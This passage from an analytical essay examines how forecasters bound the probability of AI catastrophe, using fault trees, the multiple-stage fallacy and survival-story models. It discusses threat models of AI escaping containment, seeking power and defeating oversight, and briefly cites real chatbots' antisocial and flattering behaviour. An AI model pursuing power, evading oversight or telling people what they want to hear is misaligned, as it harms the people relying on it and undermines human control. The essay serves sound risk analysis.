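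The essay describes the families as "non-mutually-exclusive". For example, a catastrophe in which terrorists release an AI that escapes their control and disempowers everybody may count as both misuse and power-seeking. If a forecaster gives 5% to Carlsmith's route, 4% to gradual disempowerment and 3% to misuse, the Fréchet bounds put the probability of a catastrophe by at least one of these routes between 5% and 12%. It is 12% only if no catastrophe belongs to more than one route.

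The essay's author guesses that if AI turns out badly, the result will most likely be a hot mess. If so, the routes to catastrophe will often overlap, and a forecaster who lists every contributing cause as a separate route will count the same catastrophe several times.

To avoid double counting, the forecaster can put the routes in order and count under each one only the cases that don't belong to an earlier route. Suppose Carlsmith's route comes first, at 5%. If gradual disempowerment adds 3% from cases outside Carlsmith's route, and misuse adds 2% from cases outside both, the total for the three routes is exactly 10%. The order doesn't affect the total as long as the forecaster's estimates are coherent.

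### Fault trees

Engineers keep track of many overlapping routes with a fault tree, a diagram familiar from nuclear safety. The event they want to prevent goes at the top, with its possible causes below it, their causes below them, and so on. A logic gate connects each event to its direct causes. An AND gate means the event happens only if all its direct causes happen, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

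Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one kind of AI catastrophe. It begins with a seed AI, a system that can create a more intelligent successor, which does the same in turn, until the process produces a superintelligence that far exceeds people in all respects. Catastrophe requires six conditions:

- It is possible to reach superintelligence in this way.
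- Somebody builds a seed AI.
- Containment fails, and the superintelligence gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world.
- Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

The tree then divides the conditions further. A seed AI might have a new design or be an emulation of a whole human brain, so an OR gate connects it to the different ways of building one. Emulation has an AND gate because it requires three steps: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital form and running the simulation.

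Each route is what engineers call a minimal cut set, a set of bottom-level events that is just enough to cause the top event. In Barrett and Baum's tree, the routes share many of their steps, which limits their combined probability. Suppose that once somebody has built a seed AI, by whatever method, there is a 10% chance that all the remaining conditions hold. A forecaster who gives 30% to a seed AI with a new design and 10% to an emulation then has two routes, at 3% and 1%. Eight more ways of building a seed AI, each at 30%, would bring the sum of the routes' probabilities to 28%. But the probability of this kind of catastrophe still can't exceed 10%, because every route needs the same remaining conditions.

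Using the wrong gate can distort an estimate more than using a wrong probability. Barrett and Baum describe the failure of containment in two ways. They first write that containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. They then write that the AI gains its advantage if it becomes superintelligent *and* nobody contains it. If each safeguard independently has a 50% chance of failing, containment fails 75% of the time with an OR gate and 25% with an AND gate. The AND gate seems right, since either safeguard could stop the AI from gaining its advantage.

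In other places, Barrett and Baum leave the choice undecided and label the gate "AND/OR?". One such gate concerns two groups of safety measures, those that designers build in before launch and those that people take while the AI is improving itself. If either group can make the AI's goals safe, the goals are unsafe only when both groups fail. If both groups are necessary, the goals are unsafe when either fails. Suppose a forecaster gives each group a 30% chance of failing and doesn't know how the failures depend on each other. The chance of unsafe goals is then between zero and 30% if either group is sufficient, and between 30% and 60% if both are necessary. Barrett and Baum suggest that an analyst could assign a probability to each version of the gate. If the two versions were equally probable, the chance of unsafe goals would be between 15% and 45%.

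The tree also has branches labeled "other", for kinds of seed AI and kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. A forecaster can leave these branches out of a lower bound but has to include them in an upper bound, with little basis for estimating their probabilities.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they thought doing so rigorously would take much more research. They also assumed, without endorsing the view, that humanity's loss of control to a superintelligence is not a catastrophe in itself. A probability for their top event would therefore be at best a lower bound on the probability of permanent disempowerment.

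Event trees run in the opposite direction, starting with an accident and branching each time a safety system or an operator succeeds or fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a reactor that loses its coolant. Carlsmith's argument resembles the branch of an event tree in which every step goes wrong. Both kinds of tree require an analyst to judge how the events depend on one another. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to neglect these dependencies.

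### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, from the early campaign to the party's convention, and assumed a 50% chance at each, as quoted in HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015). (The exact product is 1.6%.) Trump won the nomination, and Silver later admitted that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*.

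Trump's victory doesn't by itself prove that 2% was a bad estimate, because improbable things sometimes happen. Yudkowsky made a better argument during the race. By March 2016 Trump had survived four of the six stages. At 50% for each of the two remaining stages, his chance should have been 25%, but bettors on prediction markets put it at 74%. Keeping Silver's figures for the first four stages and using the market's figure for the last two raises the original estimate from 1.6% to 4.6%. The comparison is not exact, because by March bettors had learned much more than that Trump had survived four stages.

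Yudkowsky describes a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a number that is much too small. He identifies three errors behind it, and they affect a bound differently.

**Treating optional steps as required.** Yudkowsky doesn't think this error mattered much in Silver's forecast. But some of Carlsmith's critics object that AI could take over even without strong incentives to build APS systems, which would make premise 2 optional. The product of Carlsmith's probabilities covers only the case where all six premises are true, which is one of 64 combinations of true and false premises. Many of the others add little to the total risk. For example, if nobody can build APS systems by 2070, most of the danger Carlsmith describes is gone, and he says he would be much less worried for the next half-century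 if any of his premises proved false. Leaving out the other combinations is a mistake if someone presents the product as the total probability of catastrophe, but not if they present it as a lower bound.

If each step makes the next one more likely, multiplying the probabilities as if the steps were independent gives too low a number. Even people who know this find the error hard to avoid when each step is a surprise, because a surprise should change many other beliefs. Yudkowsky doubts that people who only imagine Trump winning the first four stages change their minds as much as people who watch it happen.

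A better illustration is cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Jeff Kaufman estimated its chances by multiplying the probabilities of many steps, and his figures implied only about a 3% chance that getting frozen and staying frozen would go well. A commenter pointed out that if these steps did go well, it would probably be for a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. Revival technology would then also be more likely to be developed. The commenter thought that nine in ten of the failure probabilities for the later steps should therefore fall, though some might rise.

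The same problem could arise with Carlsmith's premises. Someone who finds premises 2 to 4 unlikely may have too much faith in how companies and governments respond to danger. If all three came true, that person would have reason to expect a poor response at premise 5 as well.

**Avoiding extreme probabilities.** Many people are reluctant to give anything a probability of 99%, especially if they have read about overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and a forecaster divides it into twenty required steps. If the forecaster gives each step 95%, which sounds confident, the result for the event is 36%. To get 90%, the average step would need about 99.5%. Yudkowsky adds that a skeptic who wants a low number will be tempted to list more steps.

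This error lowers the probability of whichever outcome the forecaster divides into steps. Harms shows that it can exaggerate the risk of catastrophe when that outcome is survival. A forecaster who knows little about any particular year might give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years. Together, those estimates imply a 63% chance of catastrophe within the century, even though the forecaster hasn't considered any reason to expect one.

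To check for this bias, Carlsmith reformulated his argument with three premises instead of six. He gave 65% to APS systems being feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to unsafe ones then causing an existential catastrophe. The product was again about 5%. He also stated the premises as reasons for optimism and got about 95% for avoiding this kind of catastrophe. He recognizes that the check is weak, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

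When the steps lead to catastrophe, all three errors usually make the product too small. The product is then still a valid lower bound, though less informative than it could be. But it is not a valid upper bound, so Carlsmith's 5% should not be read as one, even for the one route it describes.

Conditioning badly can also make the product too large to be a valid lower bound. For example, a disaster that did a trillion dollars of damage might frighten governments into strict controls, which would make premise 5 less probable. A forecaster who ignored that reaction would overestimate premise 5 and set the lower bound too high.

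### Defenses of multiplying

The chain rule is a theorem, so the multiplication can't introduce an error. Yudkowsky still recommends against reasoning this way at all, and called Kaufman's cryonics estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the multiple-stage fallacy.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and had said so in a footnote. He had left out alternative routes because he thought one route to revival was far more likely than any other. He also denied having a motive to reach a low number. He had wanted cryonics to work, and before doing the calculation he had chosen a threshold above which he would sign up.

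Kaufman conceded two weaknesses. A series of imagined surprises is hard to absorb, which he considers a reason to take such predictions less seriously. His first version also had so many "other" categories that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, a problem he corrected in a later version.

Kaufman's broader defense is that two bad examples don't show that a method usually fails. Businesses use the same method to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something. If 10% of visitors click on a product, 20% of those put it in their basket and half of those pay, then 1% of visitors buy. Kaufman says that such estimates do far better than guessing the final figure directly. But businesses can count how many people complete each step, and there are no such counts for Carlsmith's premises. The success of sales forecasts therefore supports multiplying the probabilities more than it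 supports anyone's numbers for AI.

Carlsmith's defense is that a direct guess has its own bias. A claim that sounds simple, such as "AI will take over", may require many things to be true, and someone who doesn't list them may overlook how many there are. A related mistake is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of the events alone.

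Bentham's Bulldog makes the same point in defense of his five stages. He says he took care to assume at each stage that the earlier protections had failed. Harms agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful but thinks the blogger still commits all three errors. In particular, the blogger wants to take "the outside view on each step", meaning that he falls back on general uncertainty when judging a stage. Harms objects that a stage such as "better alignment methods also fail" exists only within a specific imagined world. A forecaster has to work out what that world would be like, and relying on general uncertainty tends to produce the middling numbers that Yudkowsky warns about.

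### Comparing products with direct estimates

If multiplying steps gives numbers that are too low, people who estimate an outcome both directly and by multiplying steps should usually get a lower figure from multiplying. Two sets of answers to Carlsmith's six questions allow a comparison. One is from superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) whom the company Good Judgment recruited to review his report, and the other is from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

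| | Superforecasters (medians, May 2023) | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 80% | 77% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 58% | 75% |
| 4. High-impact power-seeking | 25% | 90% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 5% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 40% | 98% |
| **Product** | **0.2%** | **44%** |
| **Overall estimate** | **1%** | **65%** |

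Both gaps are in the direction the objection predicts. The superforecasters' overall estimate is about five times the product of their estimates for each step, and Kokotajlo's is about one and a half times the product of his.

The superforecasters' gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because multiplying medians can create a gap even if everyone reasons perfectly. For example, suppose three forecasters each estimate the probability of two premises. Ann gives both premises 20%, so her product is 4%. Bob gives them 20% and 90%, and Cara gives them 90% and 20%, so Bob and Cara each get 18%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%, but the median of the three products is 18%. The gap can also go the other way. If Ann gives both premises 50%, Bob gives them 50% and 2%, and Cara gives them 2% and 50%, the product of the medians is 25%, but the median of the products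 is 1%.

Part of the gap may also come from the direct estimate. If people avoid extreme probabilities, they may also avoid saying 0.2% and settle on 1% because it sounds suitably small. So even a genuine gap would show only that the two figures are inconsistent, and we still wouldn't know which is closer to the truth.

The superforecasters' 40% estimate for premise 6 may reflect their values more than their expectations about AI. Without that premise, their medians imply a 0.5% chance of permanent disempowerment, still below their 1% estimate for existential catastrophe.

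In a separate set of questions, they estimated a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board, would exist by 2070. If it did, they estimated a 6% chance that such AI would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these probabilities gives 2.4%, twelve times the product of the six premises' probabilities. The later deadline would explain some of the difference, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

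Kokotajlo's figures avoid the problem with medians because they come from one person. He also raised the multiple-stage fallacy in his review, so he may have deliberately given an overall probability that differs from the product of his premise probabilities. But that overall figure, a 65% chance of doom by 2070, may include routes outside the six premises. For Lifland, those routes added five to ten percentage points. If they added as much for Kokotajlo, they would account for less than half of the 21-point gap between his product and his 65%.

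Soares drew a similar conclusion about his own numbers. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he gave the premises in Carlsmith's three-premise version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought this was a bit too low because he had probably not allowed enough for the fallacy and because he saw other routes to catastrophe.

Most of Carlsmith's other reviewers who answered all six questions gave overall estimates that almost exactly match the product of their six answers. They probably just multiplied, so we can't tell from their estimates whether they would have reached a higher number by judging the risk directly.

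## Estimating the ways catastrophe could be avoided

A list of routes to catastrophe gives only a lower bound, because it probably leaves some routes out. For an upper bound, a forecaster can list the ways humanity might survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and there are two main ways for each to be false:

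- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity survives if any one of these stories comes true. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four coins in sequence, where humanity survives at the first heads and is destroyed if all four land tails. The coins can be biased. The third coin's chance of heads, for example, is the probability that alignment succeeds if no scientific barrier has limited AI and nobody has managed to ban it. Each probability assumes that the earlier stories have failed, so by the chain rule, the probability of destruction is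 the product of the four chances of tails.

The paper calculates the result for five imaginary forecasters. The table gives the probability each forecaster assigns to a story succeeding if the earlier stories fail.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
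| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

The pessimist and the strong optimist differ by a factor of nine on each story, but by a factor of 6,561 on the risk of destruction. Ranges widen in the same way. A forecaster who gives each story between 5% and 25% gets a risk between 32% and 81%. (The paper has 24% for the lower figure, apparently by mistake.)

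"Destroyed" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't cover a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people free in their private lives. Many would call that permanent disempowerment, so an upper bound on the probability of destruction may be too low as a bound on the probability of disempowerment.

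The horizon is also unusually long, at a few thousand years. An upper bound for that period is also valid for 2070, but it may be far too high. To have an even chance of working for 3,000 years, oversight would need an average yearly risk of failure of about 0.023%, or one in 4,300. If that risk were constant, the chance of failure by the end of 2070 would be about 1%. The moderate optimist's 6.25% would then fall to 0.13%, even with no change in the other three stories. The danger may well be greatest in the first decades of powerful AI, so 0.13% is not a serious estimate, but it shows how much of the 6.25% can come from the long horizon.

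### The case against the strong optimist

Cappelen and colleagues argue that each story faces difficulties of its own, and that nobody should be as confident as the strong optimist.

A technical plateau would have to prevent more than superintelligence, because millions of systems with roughly human abilities might cause a catastrophe if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. Skeptics point to a shortage of training data and to weak planning in language models. Those problems might delay AI for decades, but a plateau would have to last for millennia to avoid catastrophe.

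A ban would require governments to cooperate, and every developer would have a reason to break it. An accident might persuade governments to cooperate, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But small accidents, though likely to happen, are unlikely to cause a ban. Cars, for example, are still legal even though they kill over a million people a year. A large accident would be likely to cause a ban, but is unlikely to happen.

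Alignment only requires that AI systems have no reason to destroy us; they don't also have to be good. But companies will build AI workers to compete with other people's companies, and almost any goal takes resources that humans also want. Indifference also might not last, because if the first powerful systems left for space, companies would go back to work on systems they could use.

Oversight depends on fallible people and devices, such as an operator with a shutdown switch. AI might help improve safety methods, but those methods will sometimes lag behind AI's new abilities, and the risks from such periods add up over thousands of years.

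The paper then describes what it would take to keep the risk below 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance still gives extremely powerful AI a 20% chance. That person must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work, since 20% × 25% is 5%.

The estimated risk can be low without high confidence in any of the four stories. Giving each story a probability of 53% brings the risk below 5%, and giving each 69% brings it below 1%. High confidence in a single story also lowers the risk considerably. If the moderate optimist raises the probability of the alignment story from 50% to 90% and changes nothing else, the risk drops to 1.25%.

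Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that the objections do not make such confidence unreasonable. Nation-states also have long-term goals, favor some people over others and get into serious conflicts, but that alone wouldn't convince anyone that they will destroy humanity. We would want to know how they would do it, and the answer would have to mention something like nuclear weapons and the people who control them. Svarc also accepts that power is useful for most goals, but we can't infer from this how much power an AI would seek or what it would give up to get it. A father needs some power to look after his children, for example, but more power is not always in his interest.

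Cappelen and colleagues argue that current alignment methods are inadequate. They single out training on human ratings and cite a spreadsheet of almost a hundred alignment failures. Svarc replies that half of those examples are older than the technique. This weakens the case for a low probability of alignment, but it doesn't show that the probability is 90%.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Even if every number is right, their method gives a lower bound only if the list of survival stories is complete.

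### Overlooked stories and insufficient ones

If the list is incomplete, the product counts some worlds in which humanity survives as worlds in which it is destroyed. Dung describes such a world, with many superhumanly capable systems, some or all of them misaligned and some entirely beyond human control. None of them takes over, because the others would stop it. Humanity survives for much the same reason that no person has yet destroyed it: no individual is able to, and it is hard to organize a large group to do it.

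Cappelen and colleagues classify the possibility that rivalry among AI systems saves humanity as an extreme case of oversight, alongside rescue by God or by aliens. They doubt that the balance among the systems could last through every shift in their relative power. Dung thinks their arguments may not apply if there are enough systems and they coordinate poorly. He also points out that classifying rivalry as oversight doesn't solve the problem. A forecaster who gave oversight a 50% chance while picturing inspectors and shutdown switches has not allowed for rival AIs, whatever category they belong to. If there is a 20% chance that rivalry saves humanity after everything else has failed, the moderate optimist's risk estimate should be 5% instead of 6.25%.

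A fifth story called "any other way of surviving" would make the list complete, but nobody can judge the probability of scenarios they haven't imagined. A forecaster who needs only an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe can set the fifth story's probability to zero, because any error this introduces will make the bound too high.

The result can be too low, however, if one of the listed stories doesn't guarantee survival. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises this problem for technical plateaus. Many AI systems of modest ability, spread through banks, armies and governments, could gradually make those institutions fragile and dependent on one another, until a single shock brought them down together. Financial crises develop this way without any one bank planning them.

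Suppose such a collapse has a 4% chance of destroying humanity if there is a technical plateau. The moderate optimist gives a plateau a 50% chance, so the total risk rises by two percentage points, to 8.25%. We could instead define a technical plateau as a limit so low that even such a collapse is impossible. A plateau would then guarantee survival again, but it would be less likely to happen.

### Indifference and unknown possibilities

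Grossi raised the moderate optimist's 6.25% to 9.4% because some methods of oversight need trustworthy AI and can't work once alignment has failed. He then divides oversight into methods that rely on aligned AI, methods that rely on a ban, and methods that rely on neither, since a successful ban is also a crude way of stopping dangerous systems. Humanity needs oversight only after alignment and a ban have both failed, so only the last group can still work. If the groups are equally likely, the chance that oversight succeeds falls from 50% to a third of that, or about 16.7%, and the risk becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.833, or 10.4%.

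The formula's probability for oversight already assumed that the earlier stories had failed, so the objection is to the 50%. But Grossi's replacement also relies on the principle of indifference, and it depends on how finely he divides the methods. With ten equally likely groups, nine of which had become useless, the risk would be 11.9%. The risk can't exceed the probability that the other three stories fail, which is 12.5%. A forecaster who can't judge how oversight would work after those failures can leave oversight out and use that figure as the upper bound.

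Grossi also distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that the model leaves out. One is that the list may be missing some possibilities. Engineers first developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first declined to patent the laser because it saw no use for lasers in telephones. If we can't foresee what a technology will do, we can't foresee every protection against it, or how unknown protections would interact with known ones. This is a good reason to distrust a point estimate, but not to distrust an upper bound.

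The other kind concerns the consequences of our own choices, and it can make the upper bound too low. Grossi imagines that an AI accident leads to a ban and research loses its funding. Somebody builds a powerful system anyway, mostly by letting AI improve itself, and by then safety methods are out of date. The AI might also learn from the record that people tried to prevent its existence, and treat them as a threat. He compares this to nuclear power, where accidents stopped research that might have produced safer reactors.

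A forecaster can allow for this by separating the case where nobody tries a ban from the case where a ban is tried and fails. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and oversight fails 50% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second. Oversight then fails 65% of the time on average, which raises the moderate optimist's estimate of the risk to 8.1%.

### When survival needs many things to go right

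Soares (2022) argues in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* that a lot of things all have to go right for humanity to avoid ruin. He disagrees with the idea that humanity has several separate chances and needs only one of them to succeed. He puts the probability of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes above 90%.

His list has three parts. First, conditions in the world have to make it possible to prevent disaster. Somebody must have a workable plan for doing so with AI, a leading organization must accept the plan and have time to carry it out, and governments must not interfere. Second, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment. They must notice every lethal difficulty early enough to fix it, and do much of the work before they have a general AI to study. Third, the organization that builds the AI has to care about alignment, tell real solutions from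 fake ones under great pressure, and keep its technology from leaking.

If these conditions really are necessary for survival, they give a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe. For example, if survival requires something that has a 30% chance of happening, the risk is at least 70%, whatever the other conditions are.

Soares doesn't multiply probabilities for the items, because this would be the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. A civilization able to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is very competent and would succeed at each of ten tasks with 95% probability, and a 90% chance that it would succeed at each with only 50%. Humanity's chance of completing all ten is then 6.1%. Treating the tasks as independent, each with the average 54.5% chance of success, would give 0.2%.

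Nearly all of the 6.1% comes from the possibility that humanity is very competent. Soares likewise says his confidence in a catastrophe would collapse if he expected people to become much better at handling AI than they seem to be at everything else. His evidence against this is the US government's response to COVID-19, which he says included banning private tests and seizing protective equipment that states had bought. He therefore doubts that a warning from an AI accident would lead to a sensible response.

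He also concedes that some items can substitute for others. A good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run organization, and humanity could avoid the problem altogether if someone learned to emulate human brains first. So not all the items are necessary, and the lower bound holds only for those without a substitute.

A commenter on the essay noticed a missing premise, that an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. Without it, people could fail at everything on the list and still survive. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the essay, replied that evolution never selected humans for scientific ability and that we are probably poor at it. He cited AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed 2,500 years of human thought about Go after about three days of playing against itself. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) adds that AI has many possible advantages in science,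 such as speed and mathematical ability, any one of which would be enough to outperform people quickly. However, Go has fixed rules and allows unlimited practice at no risk, and Bensinger calls the example a strong hint rather than a proof.

Lifland makes a related complaint about Carlsmith's six premises in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. In strategy board games, a "win condition" is a position from which a player is likely to win, and Lifland wants forecasters to ask how likely humanity is to reach one with AI. In one example, the main developers agree to slow down, safe AI systems of limited ability watch for dangerous ones, and researchers use the time to make progress on alignment.

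Lifland thinks that asking how a catastrophe would happen makes people underestimate the risk. They tend to picture one system or a small group of systems and forget how many developers there will be. If twenty developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that disempowers humanity, the probability that at least one does is 64%. Few forecasters would be comfortable assigning such a high probability to a step toward disaster.

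Carlsmith replied that asking about good outcomes in general is too broad, because that question also covers misuse, disappointing futures and dangers unrelated to AI. But he agreed that survival requires reaching a state in which nobody deploys a system that disempowers humanity, and that his report could have emphasized this more. Lifland answered that a forecaster can ask which states would be stable enough to avoid catastrophe without asking which would be ideal.

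### One event described from two sides

Soares calls ruin disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures is enough to cause it. In the model with four survival stories, catastrophe is conjunctive, because any one of four successes would save humanity and so all four must fail. Survival has the opposite structure in each case, so it is conjunctive for Soares and disjunctive in the four-story model. Describing an argument in terms of survival instead of catastrophe doesn't change any probability.

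The five stages used by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog can be read as steps toward catastrophe, as they were presented earlier, or as five chances to avoid it, as Harms quotes them. For example, the 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align the systems is also a 70% chance that it succeeds.

The chance that all five fail is still 2.6%. This is a lower bound on the chance of catastrophe if the five failures together guarantee it, and an upper bound if each success guarantees survival. But successful alignment doesn't guarantee survival, because people could use an aligned AI to cause a catastrophe. The blogger gives a separate 8% for misuse, so 2.6% can't be an upper bound on the total chance of AI catastrophe.

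The number does change with how many successes humanity needs. The table assumes four independent items with a 50% chance each.

| Successes needed for survival | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Any one of the four | 6.25% |
| Any two | 31.25% |
| Any three | 68.75% |
| All four | 93.75% |

Even without the assumption of independence, the Fréchet bounds imply that the risk is at most 50% if one success is enough and at least 50% if all four are necessary.

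The two structures can also be nested. Alignment, as Cappelen and colleagues define it, requires every system powerful enough to destroy humanity to have acceptable goals for thousands of years. Much of Soares's list describes what meeting that requirement might involve. If alignment needs three independent things to go right, each with a 50% chance, it has a 12.5% chance of success, and the moderate optimist's estimate of the risk rises from 6.25% to 10.9%. If each of the four stories has three such requirements, the estimate rises to 59%. A forecaster who already accounted for these requirements when giving a story a 50% chance should not lower that figure for them again.

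The disagreement is therefore about which successes are sufficient and which are necessary. Much of it depends on whether one dangerous system is enough to cause a catastrophe. Harms argues that it might be, even if nearly all superintelligent systems are aligned, because a single rogue could hold humanity hostage with a weapon able to kill all organic life. In that case, survival requires every developer to succeed. In the case Dung describes, where systems are rivals, a dangerous system is harmless as long as others can stop it. Careful developers might also use aligned systems for defense, even if alignment is hard and reckless competitors fail at it. Which view is right depends largely on whether attack is easier than defense, and no one has tested that with systems this capable.

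Another disagreement is about whether people will respond in time. Soares cites the pandemic as evidence that they won't. Optimists can point out that the Cold War powers avoided nuclear war without first achieving complete safety, and that humanity has generally got through crises despite handling them imperfectly. Neither comparison is close, because an AI could make plans, unlike a virus or a warhead.

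There is more direct evidence about whether ordinary training is enough. Bentham's Bulldog put the chance that it is at 70%, partly because existing AI models seemed "nice and friendly". Harms answered with examples of antisocial behavior by Microsoft's Sydney, OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok, and the blogger conceded that the models had been not so much nice as unable to act on their own. Harms adds that training on human approval rewards an AI for telling people what they want to hear, so an AI trained this way by slaveholders would have learned to defend slavery. These examples count against the 70% estimate, but they provide little evidence about whether a better method, a ban or a shutdown could still save humanity.

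Soares's own estimates include one way of avoiding catastrophe that is sufficient by itself. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, his probabilities for three premises leave a 23% chance of survival until 2070. About 15 of those 23 percentage points come from the possibility that the dangerous systems won't be feasible by then. Such a delay is enough for survival until 2070, but it would count for much less over thousands of years.

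### Giving weight to both structures

One published interactive model lets users enter their own probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises or combine his reviewers' estimates. Users can also choose how much weight to give this calculation relative to broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of extinction were wrong. The model includes only Carlsmith's version of the argument, in which several things must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Its builders are unsure whether several things must go right for us to survive, because that depends on how AI would threaten us. They recommend comparing Carlsmith's version with a second model that assumes they must. Participants in a workshop on the model thought Carlsmith's structure leaned toward optimism, but that simply replacing it with the pessimistic one would also be a mistake.

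The builders also found that the choice of structure can mislead people. When they replaced each of Carlsmith's probabilities with a spread of possible values, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, so being less certain made the world look safer. When the argument instead lists the things that must go right to avoid catastrophe, the same change makes the world look more dangerous.

Suppose two steps must both happen, and a forecaster thinks 10% and 90% are equally plausible probabilities for each. The product is then equally likely to be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The median is 9%, far below the 25% that comes from using 50% for each step. If the steps lead to catastrophe, the median risk is 9%, and if they lead to survival, it is 91%. But the forecaster should use the mean of the four products as the probability, and that is still 25%. Uncertainty about the inputs therefore makes neither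 catastrophe nor survival more probable, as long as the inputs are independent and their means stay the same.

Uncertainty about the structure changes the probability. Suppose a forecaster gives each of four items an independent 50% chance of success, and is 90% sure that any one success would save humanity and 10% sure that all four are necessary. The risk is then 0.9 × 6.25% + 0.1 × 93.75%, or 15%. The forecaster would have to be certain that any one success is enough to keep 6.25% as an upper bound.

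## Using physical and computational limits

If the laws of nature rule out a step that a catastrophe requires, the probability of that step is close to zero, and so is the upper bound on the probability of the catastrophe. Physicists have bounded the probability of at least two unprecedented disasters this way, and both calculations are useful comparisons for the limits people have proposed for AI.

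### Setting fire to the atmosphere

In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb worried that its heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. Fusion releases energy, which might heat the neighboring air and cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, recount that Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, considered this very improbable. But he had no data to confirm it, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The first test went ahead in July 1945, and a year later Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument in a classified report.

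Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared how fast hot air gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy when its electrons give off X-rays, which escape through the surrounding air. The burning can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. They called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor", and any value above 1 means that the reaction dies out.

Where they lacked measurements, they assumed something worse than they expected. They supposed that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide with enough energy, and that every fusion releases 17.7 million electronvolts, about the most that could help to keep the reaction going. Even so, the energy lost was greater than the energy released by fusion at every temperature. The ratio of the two, called the safety factor, fell from thousands at lower temperatures to about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees.

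A factor of 1.6 would not be very reassuring by itself, but no bomb could get the air that hot. To keep the reaction going, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air 57 meters in radius, because the products of fusion would escape from a smaller ball before transferring their energy to the air. By the report's figures, this would take all the energy from completely fissioning about 1.5 million kilograms of bomb fuel. At most 1% of a bomb's energy would be available for heating the air, so the bomb would have to fission at least 150 million kilograms, compared with about one kilogram in the first test.

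Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still wanted more research, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a purpose-built accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, and found that they fuse less often than the report had assumed. Wiescher told Advanced Science News in *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024) that people at the time of the early tests "just did not know how reliable their models and assumptions were".

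The report missed one reaction, though it had no bearing on whether the atmosphere could ignite. Neutrons from nuclear explosions turn atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon, and by the 1960s weapons tests had doubled the concentration of radioactive carbon in the air.

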